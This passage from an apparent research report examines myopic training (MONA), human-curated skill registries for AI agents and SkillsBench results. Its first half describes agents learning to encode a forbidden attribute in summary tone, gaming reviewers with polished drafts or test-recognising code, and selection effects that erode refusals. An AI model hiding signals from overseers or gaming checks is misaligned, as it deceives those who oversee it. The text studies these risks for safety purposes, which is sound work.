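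The result depends on approval being a real forecast. In another experiment, an agent rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the agent learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The agent trained with MONA did not learn to do this.

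The researchers then changed how they calculated approval. A frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the score for that decision became the summary's approval. The agent was still myopic, but the hidden signals returned because summaries that passed on the nationality led to better decisions and so to higher approval.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of setting the approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe. Applied to the form-filling script, their ranking looks like this:

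| Basis of the approval | In the case of the script |
|---|---|
| The overseer's forecast, assuming the overseer finishes the work | The programmer judges whether she could use the script for the remaining forms |
| The overseer's forecast, assuming the agent continues | The programmer judges how much the script will help agents, without watching them use it |
| A stronger forecaster's prediction | A research team or a prediction market estimates the time saved |
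| A trial by the overseer | The programmer runs the script on sample forms and scores the outcome |
| A simulated trial by the agent | Agents use the script on simulated forms, and their results set the score |
| The real outcome | The time saved over the following months sets the score |

The bottom row is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be right to use the overseer's forecast of how useful an action will be to the agent, because judging a plan is easier than producing one.

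This creates a difficulty for careful curators, because trying out a script before admitting it is good practice. They can run trials and still keep the agent short-sighted if they separate the agent's reward from the decision to admit. One person reads the draft and scores it, and the agent is trained only on that score. A trial then determines whether the script enters the registry. This separation is easy to lose, though. If a company later trains its model on the skills that passed the trial, the trial outcomes influence training after all.

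Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking in them. So a company that uses an ordinary commercial agent to draft skills is probably relying on the curators' restraint rather than on a training method like MONA.

### Drafts that look good

Under the control-incentive theorem, the approval is among the things the agent has reason to influence. This hardly matters if people write every tool, because the agent has no draft to promote. But if the agent drafts tools, people approve them, and the agent's reward depends on that approval, the premise that it gains nothing by steering the curators is false, and it has reason to make its drafts look good.

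A draft can look better than it is without containing an outright lie. The agent can write a confident description, demonstrate the script on the easiest forms, or leave out the cases where it failed. It can also tailor the script to the curator's check. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their MONA agent could still have cheated at the second step of the programming experiment by writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A form-filling script could likewise recognise the ten sample forms that a curator always uses and fill in the expected answers.

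These are single-step reward hacks, which MONA does not prevent. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can usually detect them more easily than a strategy spread over several steps. Detection still depends on how much reviewers read and how often they err.

*Open Problems with Myopia* discusses a partial remedy called *decoupling*, in which the overseer judges an action in a way that the action cannot influence. Decoupling cannot be complete, because the overseer has to learn something about an action to judge it, and anything the overseer learns may also persuade. In the essay's example, an agent plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. A supervisor who reads the propaganda may be won over, but without reading it the supervisor is less able to predict the novel's effects.

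When an agent submits a skill with an explanation of its merits, curators must also decide whether to read the explanation. If they read only the code, the explanation cannot sway them, but they may not understand what the code is for. Farquhar and colleagues let the agent argue for its action before the overseer decides, accepting that this makes single-step hacking more likely. A reasonable compromise is to have someone other than the agent write the description and choose the sample forms, though this restores some of the work that the agent's draft was meant to save.

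An agent that polishes a draft to win approval today is still acting short-sightedly. It has no reason to build up a curator's trust over fifty good drafts to slip in a bad one later, because its present reward does not include the later approval. If only the premise about steering fails, a tool that is worse than it looks enters the registry. That can do serious damage, but it does not give the agent a plan that extends across tasks.

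The conclusion needs a small correction when the reward includes approval. An agent that gets approval for useful drafts has an incentive to shape later tasks in whatever ways a curator would endorse in advance. It may learn to forecast a tool's long-term effects, because such forecasts help it predict what the curator will approve. It would then reason about the long term even though its reward is short-term. This incentive only extends to effects the curator can understand, because the agent gets no extra reward for a clever effect that the curator cannot follow.

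All this assumes that approvals feed into training. If a company buys a finished model, has it draft skills, and never trains it on the curators' decisions, their approval gives the model no new incentive. It may still produce drafts that please reviewers, because earlier training on human ratings rewarded agreeable answers, but it cannot learn from these curators which faults they tend to miss.

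### Skills that create their own demand

A registry can come to favour skills that shape later tasks even if no agent has an incentive to write them. Suppose one version of the form-filling script saves its records in a format that only the same script can read. The agent that drafted it may have picked the format for no particular reason. Agents on later tasks find these records and load the script to open them. The script's usage rises, so curators who retire little-used skills keep it.

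In a hypothetical registry of 100 skills, 5 create demand for themselves in this way. At every review, the curators retire the 20 least-used skills and admit 20 new drafts, 1 of which creates its own demand. If such skills are never among the least used, their number grows by 1 at each review and reaches 25 after 20 reviews, even though their share of new drafts stays the same. The rule for retiring skills causes this increase, which neither the agents nor the curators intended.

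Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar possibility when they explain why MONA offers no guarantee. A myopic agent can find the first step of a long strategy by accident if that step also earns an immediate reward. They think such an agent is very unlikely to find and exploit a harmful strategy this way without planning. A registry makes this somewhat more likely, because the accident has to happen only once among many drafts and the registry then preserves the result.

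Krueger and colleagues studied this kind of selection experimentally. They use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change in a system's inputs that the system itself caused, as when a news recommender drives away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. In the prisoner's dilemma described above, agents trained one at a time by directly adjusting their policies almost always defected, as they should with a discount factor of zero. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best.

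Agents in large populations then often cooperated, because the outer loop revealed the incentive that the zero discount factor had hidden. Each agent still learned only from its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate benefited at the next step, scored higher and were copied more often. The effect was greater in larger populations, which gave the outer loop more chance variation to select from, and with shorter intervals, which let it select more often.

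In a simulated news service, the same outer loop raised the recommender's accuracy faster and also caused larger changes in readers' interests. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Because Krueger and colleagues built the service so that recommendations would influence readers, the experiment shows only that the outer loop can strengthen such an influence.

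Human curators form an outer loop if they keep or drop skills according to later use. This does not by itself change the agent's incentives, because the curators are selecting skills, not agents. But if a company also compares several models and keeps drafting with the one whose skills lasted longest, it is selecting whole agents by their long-term results, and the premise that the reward ends with the task no longer describes the full process. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* makes the same distinction, expecting training on single actions to discourage this kind of cooperation and selection among whole policies to permit it.

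Selecting for performance can have other unwanted effects. Shao and colleagues ran an automatic optimiser that tried different workflows for coding tasks over 20 rounds and kept the one with the best results. The selected workflow made three attempts at each problem and chose among them. It refused 5.6 per cent of requests for malicious code, compared with 36.3 per cent for the original single-step workflow, even though its design looked harmless. The choosing step favoured the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful one when the request was malicious.

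Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves learners among copies of the environment. If a learner's action increases the reward at the next step, a different learner receives that reward. The remedy did not work in the news service. In the prisoner's dilemma, it reduced cooperation to nearly the normal level in most conditions, though cooperation remained as high as 20 per cent in some runs with small populations.

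Curators could do something similar in a registry by rotating competing scripts among departments, so that any demand one script creates goes to its rival. It would be simpler to judge skills by the time they save on a fixed set of forms that none of them has touched, instead of by popularity. The script with the private format would then gain nothing from the records it left behind. Curators would still have to notice what the format does to everyone else's work, because a test on untouched forms does not measure that harm.

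### Whether the planning has only moved

If the agent does not look beyond its task, someone else has to. One may object that the registry only moves the long-range planning from the agent to the curators, so the system as a whole is as far-sighted as before.

The mathematics of MONA supports the first half of this. Suppose the approval is exactly the total reward $V^{*}(s_{i+1})$ that a perfect planner would expect from the next state onward. The myopic agent then chooses

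$$\operatorname{argmax}_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\big[ R_i + V^{*}(s_{i+1}) \big],$$

which is the choice that the perfect planner would make. The agent acts with complete foresight while its own objective covers a single step, and all the foresight comes from the approval. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval comes from the expectations of an imperfect expert, the agent does at least as well as that expert. Myopic training removes planning from one place, and the system is then only as far-sighted as the forecasts that people supply.

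Alignment researchers have debated a general version of this objection in online forums. Critics of myopia hold that an agent can't solve a problem with distant consequences without reasoning about them. If a short-sighted agent appears to succeed, for example by imitating a wise person or satisfying a wise judge, they argue that the long-term reasoning takes place in whatever it imitates or satisfies. That reasoning is then either dangerous itself or too weak to solve the problem.

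Defenders answer that an agent can reason about the distant future without having a stake in it. A person paid to predict next year's harvest, for example, need not care how it turns out. Defenders want myopia to remove the motive to deceive, and they think an agent can lack that motive even if it reasons well about later events. Critics doubt that reasoning about the future separates so neatly from having a stake in it, because deception is one of the strategies a good long-range planner finds, and an agent that imitates a planner closely enough may copy that too.

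A human-curated registry avoids part of this dispute. The critics worry most when the far-sighted part is itself an AI system, perhaps a very fast imitation of a person, and nobody can be sure that the imitation is faithful. In the registry, the far-sighted part is a group of software maintainers who would plan ahead even without an agent. They may plan badly or dishonestly, but other people have long experience of checking such plans. A colleague can ask why they admitted a script, compare their forecast with what happened, and remove the script, none of which is possible with a plan that exists only in a model's weights.

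The second half of the objection, that the system is as far-sighted as before, is therefore true but matters less than it seems. A company can keep planning without undermining the safety argument, as long as the planning happens where people can inspect it and the agent has no separate plan of its own.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed a much larger version of the same division of labour. He suggested looking at how people produce AI systems and what tasks those systems perform, rather than picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals. Sotala (2020) defines a *service* in this sense as something that delivers bounded results for some task with bounded resources in bounded time. An agent trained on separate episodes counts as a service. A passage quoted in the reference entry *Comprehensive AI Services* describes agents as one class of product that a system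 of AI services can supply, and as unnecessary for driving progress.

In Drexler's account, capability grows as research and development adds new services, while each service stays within its task. A registry of skills used by myopic agents is a modest example. The account therefore counters the claim that growing capability requires an agent with long-range goals. It does not show that people remain in charge of the growth, because Drexler expected research and development to become automated too. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a January 2019 workshop, Drexler (2019) wrote that "Automated service development is general intelligence". A registry that develops its own skills would fit his framework but fail the test of human write access.

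The reply that people can inspect the planning therefore holds only while people do the planning. Curators might ask a model which tools the company will need next year, have an agent draft them, and approve the list because the reasons sound sensible. The model would then set the direction, even though a person approved every entry. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar danger in handing forecasts to a stronger predictor. In their loan example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality in a summary and correctly predict a high score, without mentioning that the score depends on something the overseer had forbidden. The overseer would then rely on this accurate forecast and reward the hidden signal.

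Yahoo's automated process still begins with an engineer deciding which of the company's procedures is worth turning into a skill. If a model made that choice too, the registry would still count as curated because humans would approve the skills, but the curators would no longer supply the foresight the argument relies on.

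## How much human-written skills add

A human-curated registry is worth maintaining only if its tools make a short-horizon agent noticeably better at its work. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) measured this effect directly by giving agents the same tasks with and without human-curated skills.

### The SkillsBench experiment

The revised benchmark has 87 tasks in 8 domains, including natural science, finance, cybersecurity and office work. Contributors submitted 400 candidate tasks, and the maintainers selected from these using automatic checks and their own review. The contributors estimated that a specialist working without AI would need less than an hour for 6 of the 87 tasks, one to four hours for 53, and more than four hours for 28.

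Every task has a human-written instruction, a container with the data and software, a reference solution, and a test program. The tests check fixed conditions, such as whether a calculated distance falls within a tolerance, so no person or model has to judge the result. Maintainers accept a task only if its reference solution passes all the tests.

An agent attempts each task three times with the instruction alone and three times with the instruction and a folder of skills. The instruction never mentions the skills, so the agent has to recognise a useful one from its description and open it. Skills must explain how to handle a class of problems, and automatic checks reject any skill that contains the task's filenames, constants or expected outputs.

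Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness, for a total of 18 × 87 × 2 × 3 = 9,396 attempts. They deleted the container after each attempt, so nothing an agent wrote could reach a later task. The proposed registry would likewise keep skills from task to task but not the agent's own work.

People contributed and reviewed all the skills, but a model may have drafted some of them. The benchmark screens task instructions for machine-written text but does not apply that rule to skills. The results therefore apply to human-curated skills, a slightly wider category than human-written ones.

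### The gain from curated skills

With curated skills, the average pass rate rose 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. All 18 combinations of model and harness improved. The gains ranged from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1, both in the OpenHands harness. Each pass rate comes from 261 attempts and has a margin of error of roughly four to six points, so the smallest gain could be due to chance.

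These figures replace those in the February 2026 version, which covered 84 tasks and seven combinations and reported an average gain of 16.2 points. BenchFlow, the group that maintains the benchmark, runs a public leaderboard that covered 24 combinations by June.

A gain in points is hard to compare across agents that start from different levels. Li and colleagues therefore also report the *normalised gain*, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

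$$g = \frac{p_{\text{skills}} - p_{\text{none}}}{1 - p_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{skills}}$ is the pass rate with skills and $p_{\text{none}}$ is the pass rate without them. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness went from 46.8 to 66.5 per cent, which gives

$$g = \frac{0.665 - 0.468}{1 - 0.468} = \frac{0.197}{0.532} \approx 0.37.$$

Skills reduced that agent's failures by 37 per cent. GLM 5.1 gained six points more but had failed more often without skills, so its normalised gain is almost the same.

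| Model and harness | Without skills (%) | With skills (%) | Gain (points) | Normalised gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8 | 66.5 | 19.7 | 37.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OpenHands | 45.7 | 54.1 | 8.4 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenHands | 41.1 | 48.2 | 7.1 | 12.1 |
| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7 | 58.4 | 25.7 | 38.1 |
| MiniMax M2.7, OpenHands | 18.1 | 34.9 | 16.8 | 20.5 |
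| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0 | 20.1 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Average of all 18 | 33.9 | 50.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 |

The gain also varied by subject, from 28.8 points in natural science down to 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that models have already learned a lot about code and mathematics in training, but less about specialised procedures such as processing scientific signals.

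In one task, agents use river measurements to identify places at risk of flooding. Without skills, they tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9 per cent of the time. With a skill that named the distribution the US Geological Survey uses and the function calls that fit it, the pass rate rose to 68.5 per cent. In another task, agents without skills could load the data for a spreadsheet but not build the pivot table. Step-by-step guidance for the right software library raised their pass rate from 1.9 to 40.7 per cent.

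The ten tasks that improved most gained an average of 67 points each and together account for nearly half of the total improvement across the benchmark. The other 77 tasks gained about 10 points on average. A company that builds a registry can probably expect similarly uneven results, with a few skills helping a lot and most helping a little.

### Whether stronger models gain less

The SkillsBench results only partly support the idea that curated skills might lose their value if models keep learning procedures during training. Among the 18 combinations, the six with the highest pass rates without skills gained 13.4 points on average, the middle six gained 19.2, and the lowest six gained 17.2.

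Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash fit the idea, with high starting points and small gains. But GPT-5.5 had the highest starting point and still gained 15.8 points in one harness and 19.7 in the other. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained the least, even though it had the most room to improve. It opened the task's skills in fewer than half of its attempts, and passed only 30 per cent of the attempts in which it did. A model apparently has to be fairly capable to make good use of a skill.

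The harness also affects the results, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the model. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, and 11.1 in OpenHands. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the skills in 90 per cent of its attempts in Google's harness but in 54 per cent in OpenHands, where its pass rate with skills was eight points lower.

The models of 2026 still benefit from skills, at least on tasks that people chose because skills were likely to help. In Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026), the evaluation company's own run of the benchmark, last updated in September, skills raised the average score from 36.3 to 50.8 per cent. Claude Opus 5 gained 15.3 points, and the largest gains again came from models in the middle of the ranking.

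Skills can also make up for a weaker model. MiniMax M2.7 with skills passed 34.9 per cent of the time, slightly more often than GLM 5.1 without them. A developer who prefers a less capable model, perhaps because it is cheaper or easier to oversee, could use the registry to recover some of the lost performance.

### What makes a skill help or harm

Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points and tasks with two or three gained 19.0, but tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. The two shortest groups of skill documents added 19.0 and 21.5 points, while the most exhaustive documents added 0.7. Li and colleagues conclude that focused instructions work better than complete ones.

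The evidence for that advice is weaker than it looks, because the groups contain different tasks and only five tasks have exhaustive documentation. Skill authors may also have written more for the tasks that were hardest to explain. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) describes a better test, which changed the skills but not the tasks. Over 40 tasks, the original skills raised a small model's pass rate from 26.7 to 42.5 per cent. Versions shortened by a program did about as well, at 44.2 per cent, while three kinds of rewrite scored between 29.2 and 37.5 per cent. The margins of error overlap, but shortening a skill does not seem to improve it reliably.

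What the skill contains may matter more. Li and colleagues looked at the ten tasks with the largest gains and found that their skills tended to supply things an agent could not easily work out:

- a working script with sensible default settings;
- the correct data source and its peculiarities;
- the exact file format that the tests require;
- a rule that any correct result must satisfy;
- a description specific enough for the agent to recognise the skill at once.

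Some of the gain therefore comes from better formatting rather than a better method. Better formatting may still be useful at work, since a form with the date in the wrong format may be rejected just like a form with the wrong date.

Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues compared records of attempts with and without skills and found three causes. In some tasks, including one on cruise control for cars, the skill led agents to use an elaborate procedure when a simple one would have worked. In others, such as timetabling exams, agents followed the skill's general recipe instead of a better approach they would have taken without it. The third cause was a skill that required software the agent could not debug, as in a task on detecting stolen data in network traffic.

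In all three cases, the skill gave one correct procedure without saying when to avoid it. For example, a form-filling skill that always starts by extracting every field with a script would waste time on a form with two boxes. Li and colleagues recommend that skill authors state what resources a procedure uses, where it applies, and what simpler method to use if it fails. A reviewer could check for all three before admitting a skill.

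The losses in SkillsBench were small. The largest was 7.4 points, or four of the 54 attempts at a task under each condition, so some of the 13 declines may be due to chance. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) found larger losses when it tested public skills on real software projects. Some skills lowered pass rates by up to 17.0 points because agents followed the skills' templates even where these contradicted the task's explicit instructions. A few others raised pass rates by as much as 17.7 points because they supplied steps that the agent would have left out.

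### Why the average may be too high

SkillsBench is a poor guide to how much skills help on ordinary work because of how its maintainers chose tasks. They asked for tasks that are much easier with skills, and rejected those on which skills made no measurable difference. This raises the average improvement by removing many tasks where a skill would have added nothing, though it is reasonable for a benchmark meant to compare how well agents use skills.

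The skills are also better than most. Li and colleagues took them from the top quarter on their own quality scale. The benchmark's skills average 10.1 points out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills. They call the result an "optimistic scenario". This matters less for a carefully curated registry than for a public marketplace, because the registry's curators can insist on similar quality.

*SkillsBench Review*, an independent critique of the February version, questions whether the skills match the tasks too closely. Every skill file it checked came from the person who had submitted the task. In one task, the agent had to compare hedge funds' holdings in two particular quarters, and the skill's script used the same two quarters. The script did not contain the answer, but its author had evidently prepared it with this task in mind.

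In the revised results, that task's pass rate rose from 0 to 68.5 per cent, one of the ten largest gains. Li and colleagues say contributors wrote skills independently of the benchmark, drawing on public repositories or earlier experience. Both accounts could be true if contributors adapted older skills to their new tasks. In a working registry, people usually write a skill before they know exactly which tasks it will be used for, so it is likely to fit those tasks less closely.

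The review also notes that people tend to write skills for work that recurs often, whereas the benchmark does not account for how common a task is. It includes formal proofs and specialised scientific analysis alongside ordinary spreadsheets. The benchmark also relies on automatic tests, which rule out most tasks that call for judgement, such as deciding whether a court would enforce a non-compete clause. Excluding these tasks could raise or lower the measured benefit of skills. The review suggests that skills may be most valuable for such work, but has no measurements to support this.

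All the SkillsBench tasks run through text commands in a container, so the results may not carry over to agents that operate graphical software or work for weeks. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) provides some evidence from a different setting, in which models read an expert's skill once and then answered questions. Accuracy rose from 71.4 to 86.2 per cent on a logic test and from 81.1 to 89.7 per cent on medical calculations.

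### Useful knowledge or just more text

A skill gives the agent knowledge, but it also adds text to the agent's context. Li and colleagues did not run a control in which agents received irrelevant text of the same length, so they cannot rule out that the extra text itself caused part of the gain.

In *Signal or Noise?*, a study of web development, Yang and Fan (2026) judged by hand which of 31 public skills suited which of 50 programming projects. Four models then worked through the projects with no skill, a suitable skill, or, as a control, an unsuitable skill of about the same length.

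The suitable skills made all four models slightly worse. The share of tasks solved within two attempts fell by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, although 17 to 36 per cent of skill-project pairings showed a gain. For Claude Sonnet 4, the unsuitable text alone caused a loss of 3.3 points, so most of the harm came from length. GPT-5.1 lost almost nothing from the added length, but the content of the skill misled it.

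SkillsBench's large gains are therefore unlikely to come from longer prompts, since extra text lowered performance or left it almost unchanged. However, the two studies are not strictly comparable. Yang and Fan put a skill's whole main file in every prompt, while SkillsBench agents could choose when to open a skill. Yang and Fan also tested several models that are now old.

Most of the loss occurred on easy tasks, where it ranged from 4.0 to 10.7 points. Yang and Fan think this happened because a model often gets an easy task wrong at first and then succeeds by changing a simple choice, such as how it nests the parts of a page. A skill that sets this choice in advance takes away the model's chance to correct it. Curators can avoid some of this harm by leaving out instructions for work the model already does well.

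A skill's effect on one model barely predicted its effect on another. In one case, a database skill raised Claude Sonnet 4's results by 33 points and lowered those of two other models by 22. Curators who approve a skill after testing it with one model therefore need to test it again when the company changes models. This retesting adds to the upkeep, which the simple calculation for the form-filling script left out.

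In *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested when a skill's content makes a difference. They built a library of 216,938 skills, more than half extracted automatically from research papers and technical sources. They gave four models programming and data-processing tasks, along with either three skills found by keyword search or three irrelevant skills of similar length.

On tasks the models could mostly do already, retrieved skills were no better than irrelevant ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 87 per cent of the tasks without skills, 83 per cent with retrieved skills, and 84 per cent with irrelevant ones. The other three models' scores stayed level or fell by up to two points.

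The result was very different when the models lacked the necessary knowledge. Sha and colleagues wrote 260 small tasks that depended on arbitrary rules, such as an invented way of calculating a checksum. The models solved none of them unaided, but solved between 72 and 100 per cent when given the skill that stated the rule. The design of the tasks nearly guaranteed this gain, but the result does confirm that the models read and applied the rule.

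Another 18 tasks asked for specific details from published research, such as the dose of a reagent. Again the models solved none unaided, but they solved between 61 and 78 per cent with the right skill from the library. Keyword search over the library's titles never found the right skill for any of them.

Sha and colleagues infer that a skill helps only if the task needs knowledge the model lacks, the library contains that knowledge, and the search finds it. They tested models that answered in one go, so an agent that can try things out and correct itself might need skills less often or use them better.

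Their conditions favour registries of an organisation's own procedures. A model can't learn from public training data how a particular company releases software or which spaces its forms reject. Yahoo's agents, for example, didn't know the company's internal conventions and kept breaking them.

The conditions also suggest how to adjust the SkillsBench average. If a registry has a suitable skill for 40 per cent of an agent's tasks, and the agent gains 16.6 points on those, its average gain over all its work is

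$$0.4 \times 16.6 \approx 6.6 \text{ points,}$$

before subtracting any harm from skills that it opens by mistake. The 40 per cent is invented, and the real figure will depend on how repetitive the work is.

### Finding the right skill

An agent with a large registry also has to find the skill it needs. Liu, Ji and colleagues (April 2026) tested this in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* by making the conditions on SkillsBench progressively more realistic. They collected 34,198 public skills and gave three models a search tool. The collection included the benchmark's curated skills in one condition but not in another.

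| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | Kimi K2.5 (%) | Qwen3.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Curated skills, left to the agent | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Search in the collection, with curated skills | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Search in the collection, without curated skills | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| None | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

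Claude gained 15.8 points when it was given the curated skills, 4.7 when it had to search for them, and 3.0 when they were missing. The other two models did slightly worse with general-purpose public skills than with none. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the effort agents spent following unhelpful instructions.

Even when the curated skills were directly available, Claude loaded all of them in only 49 per cent of its attempts. When the researchers added irrelevant skills to bring the total to five, that share fell to 31 per cent and the pass rate fell to 43.5 per cent. Having to search for skills caused further losses, because even the best search method placed only about two thirds of the right skills among its first five results. Loading skills did not guarantee success either. Kimi loaded them far more often than Claude, but explicitly instructing it to load them all did not improve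 its results.

A human-curated registry would usually be much smaller than this collection. Yahoo's had 87 skills. Size may also matter less than how similar the skills are. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), the search method ranked the right skill first 84 per cent of the time in a pool of 100 with randomly chosen alternatives, but only 71 per cent of the time in a pool of 5 with similar alternatives. Curators can help by merging overlapping skills and writing descriptions that make the differences clear, which is harder in a public marketplace where nobody controls the whole collection.

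Liu and colleagues also tried to repair the retrieved skills in two ways. In the first, an agent attempted the task with the retrieved skills, noted what had helped, combined the useful parts into new skills, and tried again. This raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1 to 48.2 per cent, recovering most of what it had lost by having to search for skills. Qwen3.5 improved from 26.7 to 30.8 per cent, but Kimi fell from 33.5 to 26.7, perhaps because it misjudged which skills had been useful. Some of Claude's improvement may come from having practised on the task.

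The method helped much less when nobody had written a suitable skill. With the curated skills removed from the collection, Claude's pass rate stayed at about 38 per cent. The method worked better on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of computer work that has no curated skills of its own but whose tasks the public collection covered well. Claude passed 57.7 per cent of those tasks without skills, 61.4 per cent with retrieved skills, and 65.5 per cent after refining them.

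The other repair was to improve each skill in advance, without knowing the task. When the collection included the curated skills, this raised Claude's score on SkillsBench only from 40.1 to 42.0 per cent and left Qwen3.5's about the same. Without the curated skills, Claude gained nothing, but Qwen3.5 improved from 19.7 to 24.6 per cent. In a human-curated registry, a person would have to approve each such revision. Refining skills for a single task, which helped Claude more, requires no write access to the registry and needs no approval as long as the harness deletes the new versions when the task ends.

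## What is lost when agents may not write their own tools

SkillsBench shows how much an agent gains from curated skills compared with having none. The agent might gain even more from skills that it writes and keeps without anyone's approval. In that case, a rule that only people may change the registry gives up some capability, and the *recovered share* measures how much of the gain survives the rule:

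$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{p_{\text{curated}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{self}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{none}}$ is the agent's pass rate with no registry, $p_{\text{curated}}$ is its pass rate with a human-curated registry, and $p_{\text{self}}$ is its pass rate with the best agent-written registry. All three must come from the same model, harness and tasks.

A share of 50 per cent means that the curated tools bring half the improvement that agent-written tools would bring. A share above 100 per cent means that the curated tools are better, so forbidding agents to write their own loses nothing. If agent-written tools bring no improvement, the share has no useful meaning, but forbidding them loses nothing in that case either. The share falls whenever somebody finds a better way for agents to write tools, even if the curated registry stays the same.

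### Skills written without feedback

The simplest method is to tell the agent to write a skill and then use it. Li and colleagues tried this with three of their model-harness combinations. The agent first wrote skills for a task using skill-creator, Anthropic's skill for writing skills, and then attempted the task with only those skills. Pass rates were lower than with no skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Curated skills had raised pass rates for the same three combinations by 18.2, 19.7 and 24.8 points.

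Records of the attempts pointed to three causes. Some agents never found the skills they had written. Writing them also displaced work on the task. When agents used their skills, these sometimes presented errors as fact. An agent that writes instructions before it has tried anything can draw only on what it already knows, so it has little to add and may write its mistakes into the instructions.

The skills that newer models write for themselves still help less than human-curated ones. In October, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, ran a similar comparison with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 83 SkillsBench tasks. Self-generated skills lowered the pass rate from 45.5 to 42.9 per cent. The pass rate was 48.0 per cent with a version of skill-creator adapted to run without a person, and 56.4 per cent with human-curated skills.

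In these tests the agent wrote a skill for a single task, whereas a registry holds skills for many tasks. Huang (2026) tested reusable skills in July in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four skills, one each for cleaning data, querying databases, running statistical tests and producing reports. Nobody edited the skills or chose among drafts. Nine model configurations then attempted 56 tasks, 14 for each skill.

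The models passed 68.3 per cent of the time without a skill and 67.5 per cent with the generated skill. As a control, Huang replaced each skill with one of almost exactly the same length about setting up office supplies, and the models passed 66.9 per cent of the time. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the generated skill used four and a half times as many input tokens as the task alone. Removing the worked examples, the reference notes or both made almost no difference, so a good section did not seem to be cancelling out a bad one.

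Most of Huang's models were at least a year old, and each had to answer in a single response with the whole skill in its prompt. The study also included no skills written by experts, so it does not show whether a good skill would have helped on these tasks, most of which the models could already do.

### Skills distilled from earlier attempts

Agents do better when they write a skill after attempting the task. In *MUSE-Autoskill*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that attempts a task without skills, turns any usable attempt into a skill, and tests the skill's code before keeping it. Using GPT-5.5 on 75 SkillsBench tasks, the agent averaged 47.0 per cent with no skills, 53.4 per cent with its own and 59.7 per cent with human-written ones. The human-written skills raised its score almost twice as much as its own did. On a second benchmark, the same agent scored 43, 48 and 72 per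 cent under the same three conditions.

The average combines two quite different groups of tasks. For 28 of the 75 tasks, the agent produced no usable skill, and Lin and colleagues counted those tasks as zero. Their figures imply that the agent had also scored practically nothing on these tasks without skills, so the rule did not lower its result. With human-written skills, it scored about 24 per cent on them. The whole advantage of human-written skills came from these 28 tasks, where the agent had no successes of its own to learn from.

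On the other 47 tasks, the agent's own skills were better than the human ones:

$$\frac{81.2 - 74.9}{85.2 - 74.9} = \frac{6.3}{10.3} \approx 0.61$$

In SkillsBench, the curated skill for the cruise-control task led agents to use an overly elaborate procedure. An agent attempting this task succeeded in two of five attempts without skills and in all five with a skill it had distilled itself.

The 61 per cent figure probably overstates what is lost through curation, because the agent tested each skill on the same task it had distilled the skill from. A skill made that way can contain details of a particular solution, which SkillsBench forbids in the curated skills.

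### The Skill∞ loop

Tao and colleagues give the agent a method for improving a skill over several rounds. An optimiser, built on the same model and harness as the agent that does the tasks, starts from a seed skill that identifies the task but offers only generic advice. It then repeats six steps:

1. Read an archive of earlier versions, with their scores and reviews.
2. Have agents try the current version on practice tasks, and read the records to find out why they failed.
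3. Write one or two revised versions, each with the evidence for the change, its predicted effect and a result that would prove the prediction wrong.
4. Obtain a score for each revision on validation tasks.
5. Send each revision to a reviewer, a separate agent session that has not seen the optimiser's reasoning. The reviewer rejects revisions that change nothing of substance, that agents never open or that are unusable.
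6. Choose the version to build on next, or stop.

The optimiser may revise each skill at most four times. In one task, exporting the parts of a 3D scene to files, agents with the seed skill failed every test. Records of the practice attempts showed that they exported each part correctly but assembled the combined files incorrectly. The optimiser added a script and rules for grouping the parts, and the next agents passed all five tests.

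A skill called the *meta-skill* contains the six steps, so the optimiser can use them to improve the meta-skill too. It scores a revised meta-skill by how much the task skills improve when an optimiser follows it.

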